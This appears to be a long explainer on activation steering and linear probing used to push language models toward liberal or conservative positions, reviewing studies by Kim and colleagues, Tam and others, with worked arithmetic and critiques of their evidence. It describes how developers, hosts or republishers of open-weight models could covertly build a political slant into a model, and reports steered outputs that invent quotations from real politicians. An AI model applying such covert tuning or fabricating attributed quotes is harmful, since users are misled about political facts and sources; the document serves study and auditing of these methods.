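# Activation steering as a means of giving language models a political slant

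## What is activation steering, and how could it give a language model a political slant?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's question. Researchers have steered models toward flattery, truthfulness and talking about weddings. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered answers toward liberal or conservative positions in American politics. The same tools can also reduce a political lean, or restore answers on topics a model has learned to refuse.

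Activation steering is a form of representation engineering, which covers any method that reads or changes how a concept appears in a model's internal numbers. The field grew quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers, most of them less than a year old at the time.

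### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's numbers separately. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the open models that Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

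A layer adds its results to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. If r(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final hidden state, r(L), and a stored list of numbers, u(t), for every token t in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probability that t is the next token is proportional to exp(u(t) · r(L)). The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

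Because the residual stream is a sum, anything added at layer 13 remains in the input to layers 14 and up. Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a hidden state further along that direction expresses the concept more strongly. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as a politician's party, from hidden states or head outputs. Probes succeed for many concepts, but the hypothesis remains in dispute. Wehner and colleagues list rival proposals in which concepts form clusters, circles or curved surfaces.

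### Steering and erasure

Let h be a hidden state and v a steering vector of length 1 that points toward some concept. Steering adds a multiple of v:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward the concept, a negative α pushes away from it, and the size of α sets the force. Concept erasure removes whatever amount of v the hidden state already contains:

h' = h − (v·h)v

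The dot product v·h is the projection of the hidden state h on the direction v, and it measures how far h lies along v. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and v pointed toward conservative text. The projection would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| Operation | New hidden state | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Steering, α = 2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
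| Steering, α = −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 |
| Erasure | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Steering shifts every hidden state by the same amount regardless of its content, so a strength of −4 would move this one past zero to −1.4, toward liberal text. Erasure changes each hidden state by whatever amount brings its projection to zero. A politically balanced passage may well have a nonzero projection, so erasure doesn't guarantee neutrality. *LEACE* (2023) derives a projection that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept, while changing the hidden states less than the plain formula does.

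Under the scoring rule above, adding αv would multiply the odds of token a over token b by exp(α(u(a) − u(b))·v) if the later layers did nothing new in response. With α = 2 and (u(a) − u(b))·v = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. In a real model the later layers do respond, so adding the vector at a middle layer can change what the model computes next, and therefore the argument of a whole paragraph. The formula can't predict these changes, so experimenters try different layers and strengths and look at the output.

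Some methods steer at one layer, others at many, and others change the outputs of selected attention heads. Erasing a direction usually requires intervening at more layers, because a later layer can add the deleted component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at all 80 layers for this reason. Even then, some of the targeted behaviour remained.

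### Where a steering vector comes from

The standard method compares hidden states from contrasting prompts. Turner and colleagues introduced it as "activation addition" in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). To make their best-known vector, they ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at a chosen layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued an unrelated sentence. The method needed only two prompts and no training, whereas earlier methods needed a trained classifier or a new numerical search for each vector. In the expanded 2025 version of the paper, a vector for weddings made the small model GPT-2-XL write about weddings in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it.

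A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than one respect. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reported that the one-pair method failed for some behaviours and depended on the exact prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question printed twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, and the two copies end in "A" for yes and "B" for no. The steering vector for a layer is

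v = (1/n) × Σ (hidden state with the first ending − hidden state with the opposite ending),

where n is the number of pairs and the model reads off each hidden state at the answer letter. Everything that the two copies share cancels in the subtraction, and accidental differences tend to average out. Dividing the result by its own length gives the unit vector that the formulas above assume.

A political steering vector needs political pairs, such as a question about taxes with a conservative answer in one copy and a liberal answer in the other. The vector will include any consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs, wanted or not. If the conservative answers are also angrier, or always carry the letter "A", anger or the letter becomes part of the "conservative" direction. Wehner and colleagues therefore prefer closely matched pairs with the answer order shuffled. Panickssery and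 colleagues found that steering with large multipliers damaged the quality of the text, as judged by both human readers and a GPT-4 grader, and they kept to a modest range.

### Measuring a political position

A slant is a consistent lean in the positions, framing, sources or omissions of a model's political answers, measured against a stated baseline. In a steering experiment, the baseline is usually the same model with steering switched off. Someone outside the experiment has to choose a baseline, such as the average voter or the balance of parties in a parliament, and a model may be to the left of one baseline and to the right of another. Studies of political steering mostly use three measures of slant.

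**DW-NOMINATE** scores use recorded yea and nay votes to place members of the United States Congress on a line from −1, most liberal, to 1, most conservative. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the procedure in the 1980s. Voteview's *About the project* compares the result to a road map on which legislators who vote alike are close together. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) explains the underlying model with a legislator who would ideally spend $300 billion on defence, likes $250 billion less, and likes $200 billion less again. This legislator will probably vote yea if the yea outcome is closer to $300 billion than the nay outcome is, though the model allows for errors and favours. The algorithm searches for the positions of legislators and bills that jointly make the recorded votes most probable.

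The scores summarize voting, which reflects more than belief. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to the method, notes that party pressure and constituents' wishes also affect the scores. The method doesn't account for protest votes, so a left-wing member who rejects a party bill for being too timid can look more moderate than she is. The guide gives Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as members whose placement puzzles readers. Everson and colleagues report that the argument over whether to use the scores at all has died down because the scores agree closely with rival measures. Researchers use the scores to label text that a language model writes in the name of each lawmaker, so the measure depends on American politics and on how the model represents the people it imitates.

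**The Political Compass Test** is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses a reconstruction of the scoring in which 17 propositions count towards the economic axis and 45 towards the social one, and both axes run from −10 to 10.

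The test is popular with researchers and the most heavily criticised of the three. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave it to language models had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, none of the ten models tested answered every item validly. The most compliant gave a valid answer about three times in four, and four models gave none. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued both sides, which is reasonable but which the test cannot score.

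Even when forced to choose an answer, the models did not respond consistently. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Across ten such rewordings, the spread in overall position was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them when asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions. Neither model shifted from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

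Those models date from 2023, and newer ones comply more readily. The Qwen-3 models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested almost always picked an option when told to give only one choice. That solves the problem of missing answers, but it doesn't show that the chosen option matches what the model would write in an essay. The reasons for keeping the test are mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the fixed format loses much of what a model might say, but defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models.

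The objection about wording is weaker against steering experiments than against claims about what a model "believes". An experimenter can hold the wording fixed and change only α, so the wording can't cause a shift in the score. The size of the shift may still depend on the wording chosen, and a shift on the quiz is weak evidence of a shift in the summaries and explanations that people request.

**Voting-advice questionnaires** come from websites, common in Europe, that compare a voter's answers on current policy statements with the positions of the parties in an election. They show which parties a model agrees with, which is more concrete than a point on a compass. Gurgurov and colleagues describe a study by Hartmann and others that put 630 such statements to ChatGPT and found an overlap of more than 72% with Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. They also describe a dataset called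 ProbVAA, which covers seven EU countries and rewords the statements to check that a model's answers stay the same. Larger models in that work leaned left overall and on climate, but right on law and order, which a single left–right score would hide. The statements date quickly and apply to only one country's politics. Models also usually still have to choose from fixed answers, so the criticism from Röttger and colleagues applies here too.

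### Absorbed and imposed slants

A model can have a political slant without anyone having steered it. Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven open models in 14 languages and found that, within each model family, the larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers, though results in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian departed from this pattern. They also cite earlier work by Santurkar and others, which found that models leaned conservative after their first round of training and that models further trained on human ratings moved left. Such slants can arise unintentionally from the mix of training texts or the raters' preferences.

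An imposed slant is one that somebody chose. Test scores can't show whether a slant was imposed, since a model could score −4 on the economic axis whether or not anyone chose that slant. An imposed slant can also be open, as when a party publishes a chatbot that argues for its programme and says so on the first screen. Covert tuning is a deliberate change to a model's political output that its users are not told about. The change can be in any direction, so a company that quietly steers its model toward the centre is also doing covert tuning.

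### Who could apply steering

Steering requires access to the model's hidden states. Turner and colleagues note among the limits of their method that ordinary customers, who send text to a company's server and receive text back, lack this access. Three kinds of actor have it.

A model's developer has full access to it, and could steer it as readily as retrain it or give it hidden instructions. A company that hosts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify, has the same control over the hidden states even though it had no part in the training. It can add the steering vector on its own servers, change its strength from one request to the next, and turn it off again, all while the weights on its disk stay identical to the ones the developer published.

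Someone can also modify an open-weight model and republish it with the steering built into its weights. Steering is normally applied while the model runs, but Wehner and colleagues observe that adding a steering vector to the output of a feed-forward layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias, a fixed list of numbers that is part of the weights and that the layer adds every time. Erasure also has a counterpart that edits the weights. The modifier makes the change once and uploads the file, and everyone who downloads it runs the steered model without special code. The republisher can't later adjust the strength or treat one user differently from another, but every copy has the slant, including copies run by operators who don't know about it.

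## How is a political direction found inside a model, and what happens when it is pushed along it?

To find a political direction, a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the known political labels of prompts or texts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading them. The probe has one coefficient for each number it reads, so its coefficients can also serve as a steering vector. Kim and colleagues took their labels from votes in Congress and probed single attention heads. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) labeled 190,491 tweets from politicians by party and probed whole hidden states.

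### Predicting votes from attention heads

Kim and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, three open chat models with about 7 billion weights each. They prompted each model to speak as the US president and as everyone who held a seat in the House or Senate during the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), 552 politicians in all. The prompt asked for a statement by the politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". While the model processed this prompt, the researchers recorded each attention head's output, a list of 128 numbers, and matched it with the politician's DW-NOMINATE score.

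They then fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 heads. A probe predicts the score y as θ·x, where x is the head's output and θ is a list of 128 coefficients. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimizes

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the second penalizes large coefficients. Without the second term, a probe could easily fit chance patterns, because it has 128 coefficients and learns from only 276 politicians, half of the sample. For Llama 2's best head, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the Spearman correlation of the predictions for the other half from 0.82 to 0.85. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

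| Model | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Average of 32 best heads | Same heads, news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes are small neural networks that can fit curves as well as straight lines. They did almost no better than the linear probes, and slightly worse on Mistral, as one would expect if ideology lies along a direction. When Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best of the 1,024 heads reached about 0.15, so chance explains little of the original result.

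Party alone could explain much more of the correlation. In an evenly split legislature whose parties don't overlap, a probe that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would reach a correlation of 0.87. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members within each party at random would reach 0.75. The 116th Congress was close to such a legislature. Correlations around 0.85 are therefore strong evidence that the heads encode party, but much weaker evidence that they distinguish moderate Democrats from radical ones.

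Probes can also pick up a signal from the politicians' names alone. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and obtained the same 0.854 for Llama 2, and 0.881 for Llama 3.1 8B. He then gave the models a task with no political content, spelling each politician's name backwards. Probes trained on those runs still reached 0.771 and 0.682. The scores are higher when the models are asked for a political statement, but the models evidently associate a name such as Elizabeth Warren with a party or reputation whatever the task.

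Kim and colleagues ran two tests of whether their probes had learned more than names. In the first, they prompted the models to report as each of 400 American news outlets and applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers, without retraining them. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced groups of analysts score individual articles. The last column of the table gives the results. The test shows that one direction works for both politicians and media, but the probes could still be relying on names, because outlets' names have reputations too.

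Kim and colleagues had models write essays on policy issues and applied a probe to an attention head's output at every token, which gave a running score of the text's slant. In an essay on immigration, the score moved toward liberal where the model listed economic benefits and toward conservative where it turned to the problems immigration can cause. The researchers present this as a way to monitor slant, but they showed it through examples and left a systematic evaluation to later work.

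Anyone who wants to use probes as audit tools can't assume that a score of zero marks the political centre. In the researchers' own figures, the running score across 90 unsteered essays per model averaged slightly conservative, at about 0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.14 for Mistral. But when the same models wrote unsteered statements for the steering experiment, an outside grader placed them on the liberal side. The prompts differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

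### Steering three models with the probes

A probe can succeed without the model making any use of the information it reads. To test for use, Kim and colleagues changed the output of the best-predicting heads at every token:

x' = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output, so the push scales with how much each head normally varies, and a positive α pushes toward conservative text. The researchers tried α values of 0, ±10, ±20 and ±30, which are not on the same scale as strengths for a vector of length 1, and steered between 16 and 96 heads at once. The models wrote statements on nine issues, from abortion to free speech, each beginning "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They wrote one for each combination of model, issue, α and number of heads, for a total of 1,134.

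OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each text on a seven-point scale. To check the ratings, the researchers had three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rate 21 of the texts. GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with the average human scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 21 texts came from Llama 2, however, so this check did not cover Mistral or Vicuna. The printed grading instructions define 1 as strongly conservative and 7 as strongly liberal, but in the results high scores mean conservative, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale before the analysis.

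The ratings moved in the intended direction in all three models. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that steering strength accounts for about 37% of the variation in ratings for Llama 2 and about 15% for the other two. Steering more heads worked better. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and had the least effect on trust in science and free speech, perhaps because the models represent a narrower range of positions on those topics. On gun control and climate change, steering affected length as well as position, with the liberal texts much longer than the conservative ones.

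The printed examples show that a shift can be incomplete. At α = 20, Llama 2's statement on same-sex marriage opens by saying that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, regardless of gender, but the next sentence defines marriage as between a man and a woman, on biblical grounds. The immigration text at the same strength is more consistent. It calls for merit-based entry and rejects "socialism or globalism".

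Kim and colleagues also asked Llama 2 about two events from after its training data ended: a law promoting nuclear power and the 2023 strike by American car workers. They gave it neutral summaries of both. The correlations between the strength of the push and the slant of the text were 0.479 and 0.470, with 21 texts per event. The model supported the nuclear law whichever way they pushed it, but the liberal version stressed the climate and marginalized communities, while the conservative version stressed independence from Russia and China. The model can't have memorized partisan reactions to these events, so the push must act on something more general than stored opinions about particular news.

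Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. At strengths beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the texts coherent, and at −50 Mistral repeated one phrase over and over.

The effect of steering depends on the layer as much as on the strength. In Llama 2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between strength and slant. Steering heads from layer 22 upwards gave a correlation of −0.022, effectively zero, although a head in layer 26 predicted votes almost as well as the best head in the model. Either the model makes little use of ideology in those late heads, or too few layers remain for the change to produce a different argument.

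*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) trained probes on DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B and also found the strongest ideological signals in the middle layers. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B at one layer at a time and got the cleanest shift from the middle layers. Steering at very early or very late layers either badly distorted the hidden states or barely moved them. Gurgurov and colleagues have since steered attention heads in several languages, and Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, has applied directions learned from lawmakers to other political tasks.

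### A partisan direction learned from tweets

Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, objects that language models produce talk, and a voting score contains no information about how partisans talk. She therefore used tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, labelled by the author's party. Because her probes use what politicians wrote, Nourji's finding about names applies to them less directly. But they have a similar weakness, since a probe can do better by recognizing a member's district or favourite topics unless all of that member's tweets are in the same part of the data.

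The researcher studied one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When she asked it directly for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. Many tweets give no clue to the author's party. Senator Rand Paul, for example, wishes his followers a happy Festivus every December. She then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each tweet, at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on these states to estimate the probability that the author is a Republican.

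Tam measures success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and changed little after that. At layer 18, the probe's direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out from training. She chose this layer for steering because the partisan signal is stable there and many later layers can still respond to a change.

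The simpler method of subtracting the average Democratic hidden state from the average Republican one did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715 at the same layer. Tam concludes that partisanship in the model has more than one dimension. That may be right, but a similar gap can arise when the parties differ by a single fixed shift. Suppose a hidden state had two entries, and Republican tweets averaged 1 higher on both. Within each party, the first entry varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second varied with the topic of the tweet, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The difference of means, (1, 1), weights the entries equally, so variation in topic obscures the party difference and the AUC is about 0.71. A trained probe relies almost entirely on the first entry and reaches about 0.93, a gap nearly as large as Tam's.

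The direction that best detects party is also not necessarily the best one for changing text, so a high AUC does not show how well a direction will steer. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of finding political directions in eight models. The worst at detection uses the direction along which contrasting pairs of statements differ most. It averaged 54% accuracy on Mistral 7B, compared with 95% for linear probes and 50% for guessing. Yet its vectors still steered Mistral's answer on whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, toward redistribution in one direction and toward a defence of inheritance in the other. The method classifies a statement only by whether its projection is above or below zero, so a badly placed dividing line may account for some of its errors.

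### What the model wrote when pushed

Tam pushed the hidden states at layer 18 by 15% to 30% of their own length, toward either party, while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. In a separate condition she removed the partisan direction, which is the erasure operation. She prints the results for five of the prompts:

| Prompt and strength | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
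|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would", 15% | A step back for patient care | Fairer and more effective health care for everyone | "A nightmare for taxpayers" |
| "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", 20% | Good for low-paid workers, with possible job losses | Higher earnings for 41 million workers | A cost of $1,200 a year for the average family |
| "Repealing Obamacare would", 20% | A public health crisis | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people with existing illnesses |
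| "Packing the Supreme Court would be", 20% | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, then a defence of enlarging the court |
| "Bernie Sanders represents", 30% | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing, a champion of the working class | "The radical left" |

Tam finds that the model sometimes reverses its stance, as on Medicare for All, and sometimes keeps the substance but changes its vocabulary, tone and style of argument. She also finds that it sometimes invents statements and attributes them to real people.

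The reversals on health care and the minimum wage are striking because only the added vector differs. Her conclusion that the direction "reliably flips stances" goes further than the printed evidence, in which seven of the ten pushed completions lean the expected way. The model warned against repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed right or left. It opposed adding seats to the Supreme Court, which mostly Democrats supported, when pushed left, and argued that adding seats would be constitutional when pushed right.

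Tam treats the Obamacare pair as a change of register because the leftward version quotes a Democratic senator and the rightward version cites medical charities. But the American Cancer Society, one of those charities, is not especially conservative. If register can mean any difference between two texts, almost any pair of completions will count as successful steering.

Tam also doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed each pattern, and no independent raters scored the outputs. She reports no pushes of the same size in random directions, which would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model. Kim and colleagues' experiment is stronger here because their grader rated every text and the slant followed the sign and strength of the push across all nine issues, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce. Tam's experiment establishes that a push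 at one layer can reverse a position, but not how often it does so.

### Invented quotations

At the weakest setting, 15%, the rightward completion on Medicare for All quoted Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, as predicting a "massive tax increase" of 20–30%. The leftward completion on the Supreme Court described Barack Obama calling expansion a grave threat at an online fundraiser. Tam could not trace such statements to anything these people had said. Across the wider set of prompts, leftward pushes produced invented remarks attributed to Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky and Senator Debbie Stabenow, among others, and rightward pushes produced remarks attributed to the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit.

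Tam considers the fabricated quotations her most serious finding, because a quotation from a named person looks like evidence and is hard for a reader to check. She argues that the direction carries information about who speaks for which side, so the model picks a suitable speaker and writes a line for them. The choice of Brooks fits this account, but the Offit and Obama quotations fit it less well. Offit, a vaccine researcher, is a less obvious voice of the American right. Obama is a suitable speaker, but the position attributed to him is not one that suits him.

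It is also uncertain how far steering causes the inventions. Removing the partisan direction produced one too, a newspaper byline for the legal scholar Jonathan Turley with a date and time. "Packing the Supreme Court would be" reads like the start of a news article, and news articles contain bylines and quotations. Tam prints no unsteered completions for comparison, so we don't know how often Llama invents quotations on such prompts without steering. Kim and colleagues print statements that begin with "I believe that", and none of them attributes words to a living person, even at α = ±20. The model may quote people because of the prompt's form, with steering determining only whom it quotes.

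### Prompts without political content

The partisan direction also affected answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Tam asked the model where in the United States it is best to move. It recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left by 15%, and, citing cost, Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. When asked about the American Dream, it brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the brutal treatment of Black Americans when pushed left, and an episode of a conservative radio show about liberty when pushed right.

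Tam reports that steering did not change the answers to questions about which car to buy and how to power a home. She infers that the direction affects only subjects that were already partisan in the training data. The five printed examples offer limited support for this. Asked about the biggest challenge facing young people, the model mentions climate change when steered left, and the lack of affordable housing and decently paid jobs when steered right, though these are not particularly conservative concerns. One car answer names a Honda and the other a Tesla and a Toyota Prius, but the difference does not follow party lines. A model that samples its words may recommend different cars or cities on two unsteered runs, so only repeated runs could separate the effect of steering from ordinary variation.

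The relocation answers are the most interesting case for covert tuning because each list is a reasonable answer, and a user who saw only one would find no political claim to object to.

Tam argues more broadly that the model infers a user's party and reflects it back, but her experiments don't test this. Her probes show that a politician's party can be detected in the model's hidden states from a tweet, and her pushes show that the direction can change an answer. However, she applied those pushes herself. No experiment varied the user and checked whether the hidden states moved along the direction without intervention and changed the reply.

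### What the direction contains

A probe finds a direction that separates two parties but doesn't show what that direction consists of. To investigate this, Tam used sparse autoencoders, which are separate neural networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of components, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Hers had 32,768 features for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The first versions rebuilt the hidden states well but used more than 27,000 features at a time, too many to interpret, so she switched to a design that allows only 64. At layer 18, a probe using these features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full hidden state, so the 64 features retain most of the partisan signal.

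She then examined the ten features that carried the most weight in predicting party. Five were recognizable political themes. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 all came from Democrats. The other five were harder to interpret. One responded to heated language from either side, and its top 30 were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

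The "Republican" direction therefore consists largely of talking points from American politics between 2016 and 2023, plus some material that nobody has identified. It also includes the slogans and attacks in politicians' tweets, which may partly explain why completions pushed along it sound like press releases. An operator who wanted a calm essay with a conservative conclusion might do better with a direction learned from calm essays.

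### Why removing the direction leaves a lean

Tam concludes that removing the partisan direction weakens partisan content without guaranteeing neutrality. If partisanship were a single direction, removing it should leave neutral text. With the direction removed, the model wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders and a balanced text on the minimum wage, but it still called Medicare for All a step backwards, repealing Obamacare a health crisis, and packing the Supreme Court a disaster. Tam describes the Supreme Court result as left-leaning, although the printed text opposes expansion, which was the usual Republican position. She offers three compatible explanations for the remaining slant.

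One explanation is that the model leans left in general, because of its training texts or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Such a lean could be spread throughout the weights, in which case deleting one direction wouldn't remove it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers, and the texts Kim and colleagues generated without steering were also liberal. A general lean could explain the answer on Obamacare, but not why the model rejected Medicare for All.

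Tam also suggests that one direction is too few, and Hu and colleagues offer some support for this. They divided politics into four dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and social), had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements on 970 news headlines, and found a separate vector for each side of each dimension. In the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B, vectors from different dimensions pointed in largely different directions. Probes trained on one general left–right axis also lost accuracy on new kinds of statements, while the separate probes kept their accuracy. So a model could lose its general party direction but keep a view about markets or authority.

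Tam's own numbers imply that some party information remained after the removal. Some linear classifier can detect party unless the two parties have the same average hidden state, which the LEACE method ensures. Removing a probe's direction makes the averages equal only if they differ along that direction alone, and the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 shows that they also differ along others. In the two-entry example, removal deletes almost all of the first entry but leaves the parties nearly 1 apart on the second, so a new probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.61. Tam doesn't report training a new probe after removal, which would measure how much party information survived in Llama.

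Her remaining explanation is that later layers restore the signal. She removed the direction only at layer 18, and the layers above can rebuild it from related information elsewhere in the hidden state. Other researchers erase a direction at every layer to avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues observed later layers changing a political signal in a different way, evidently turning a steered opinion into a refusal to give one. They asked Mistral 7B about taxing the rich, pushed it right, and applied the model's final word-scoring step to the hidden state at each layer to see which word scored highest. The push made "negative" the leading candidate, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. In Llama 3 8B, a push against the lean of the statement under discussion strengthened the word "neutral".

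A projection of zero may not be neutral. A logistic regression learns an offset as well as a direction, so its dividing line between the parties can fall above or below zero, and removing the direction may leave every hidden state slightly on one party's side. The prompts are also a problem, because even a model with no partisan signal would have to complete a sentence like "Packing the Supreme Court would be" with a judgment.

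## Does political steering hold up across tasks, languages, countries and models?

Political steering carries over to other languages and to some other tasks, but the effect can weaken, disappear or reverse. Vectors learned from English text shift a model's answers in Turkish and French, and in some languages they also make many answers unusable. Vectors learned from American lawmakers change which texts a model labels as biased, but barely change its prediction of how a liberal will vote. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tam used American politics and English prompts, so they can't show how far the method extends.

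### English vectors in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors learned only from English. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell liberal statements from conservative ones, using 1,280 examples of each, and selected the 256 heads whose probes performed best. For each selected head, they subtracted the average output for conservative statements from the average for liberal ones and scaled the difference to length 1. They steered as Kim and colleagues did, but used this vector instead of the probe's coefficients and measured the standard deviation along it. To steer the model toward conservative views, they reversed the vector. Their main setting, α = 25, moves each selected head's output by 25 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

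The most accurate probe, at 0.90, was in layer 30 of 32, and many other accurate probes were in layers 26 to 31. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, steering heads that late in the model had no effect. If Llama 3.1 works the same way, many of the 256 heads may contribute nothing, and a smaller set from the middle layers might work as well while disturbing the model less.

The researchers gave the steered model the Political Compass Test in 11 wordings and had it always choose the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't change its answers. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings, whichever way the researchers steered. They also applied the same English vectors to Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, and report that the answers shifted in all four. They plot the new positions on the compass but don't give coordinates, so readers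 can't closely compare the size of the shift between languages.

They do print how often the model failed to give a usable answer. At α = 25, the averages were:

| Language | Unsteered | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

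According to the caption, these figures are counts, so the liberal push would have spoiled more than half of the Turkish answers to the test's 62 propositions. Similar figures in another table are described in the text as percentages, and if these are percentages too, the push spoiled about a third. Under either reading, English was almost unaffected, while Turkish was badly affected by the liberal push and Romanian by the opposite one. At α = 30, the Romanian figure was above 34 for both directions. Official language support doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama supports French but not Slovenian.

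Missing answers can also distort the compass position. The scoring adds a small constant to the weighted answers on each axis and divides by a fixed number, so a blank questionnaire would score about 0.05 on the economic axis and 0.12 on the social one, almost exactly in the centre. If unusable answers add nothing to the score, a left-leaning model that stops answering appears to move right. Some of the Romanian shift under the conservative push could have arisen this way, but the English result does not have this problem.

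The model's political positions also varied by language before steering. Of the 91 pairs of languages, 19 differed significantly on the social axis, including English and French, English and Romanian, and English and Slovenian. Only two pairs differed on the economic axis. An operator who applied the same vector at the same strength for all users would therefore give them answers with different political slants depending on the language they wrote in, even if the vector worked equally well in each.

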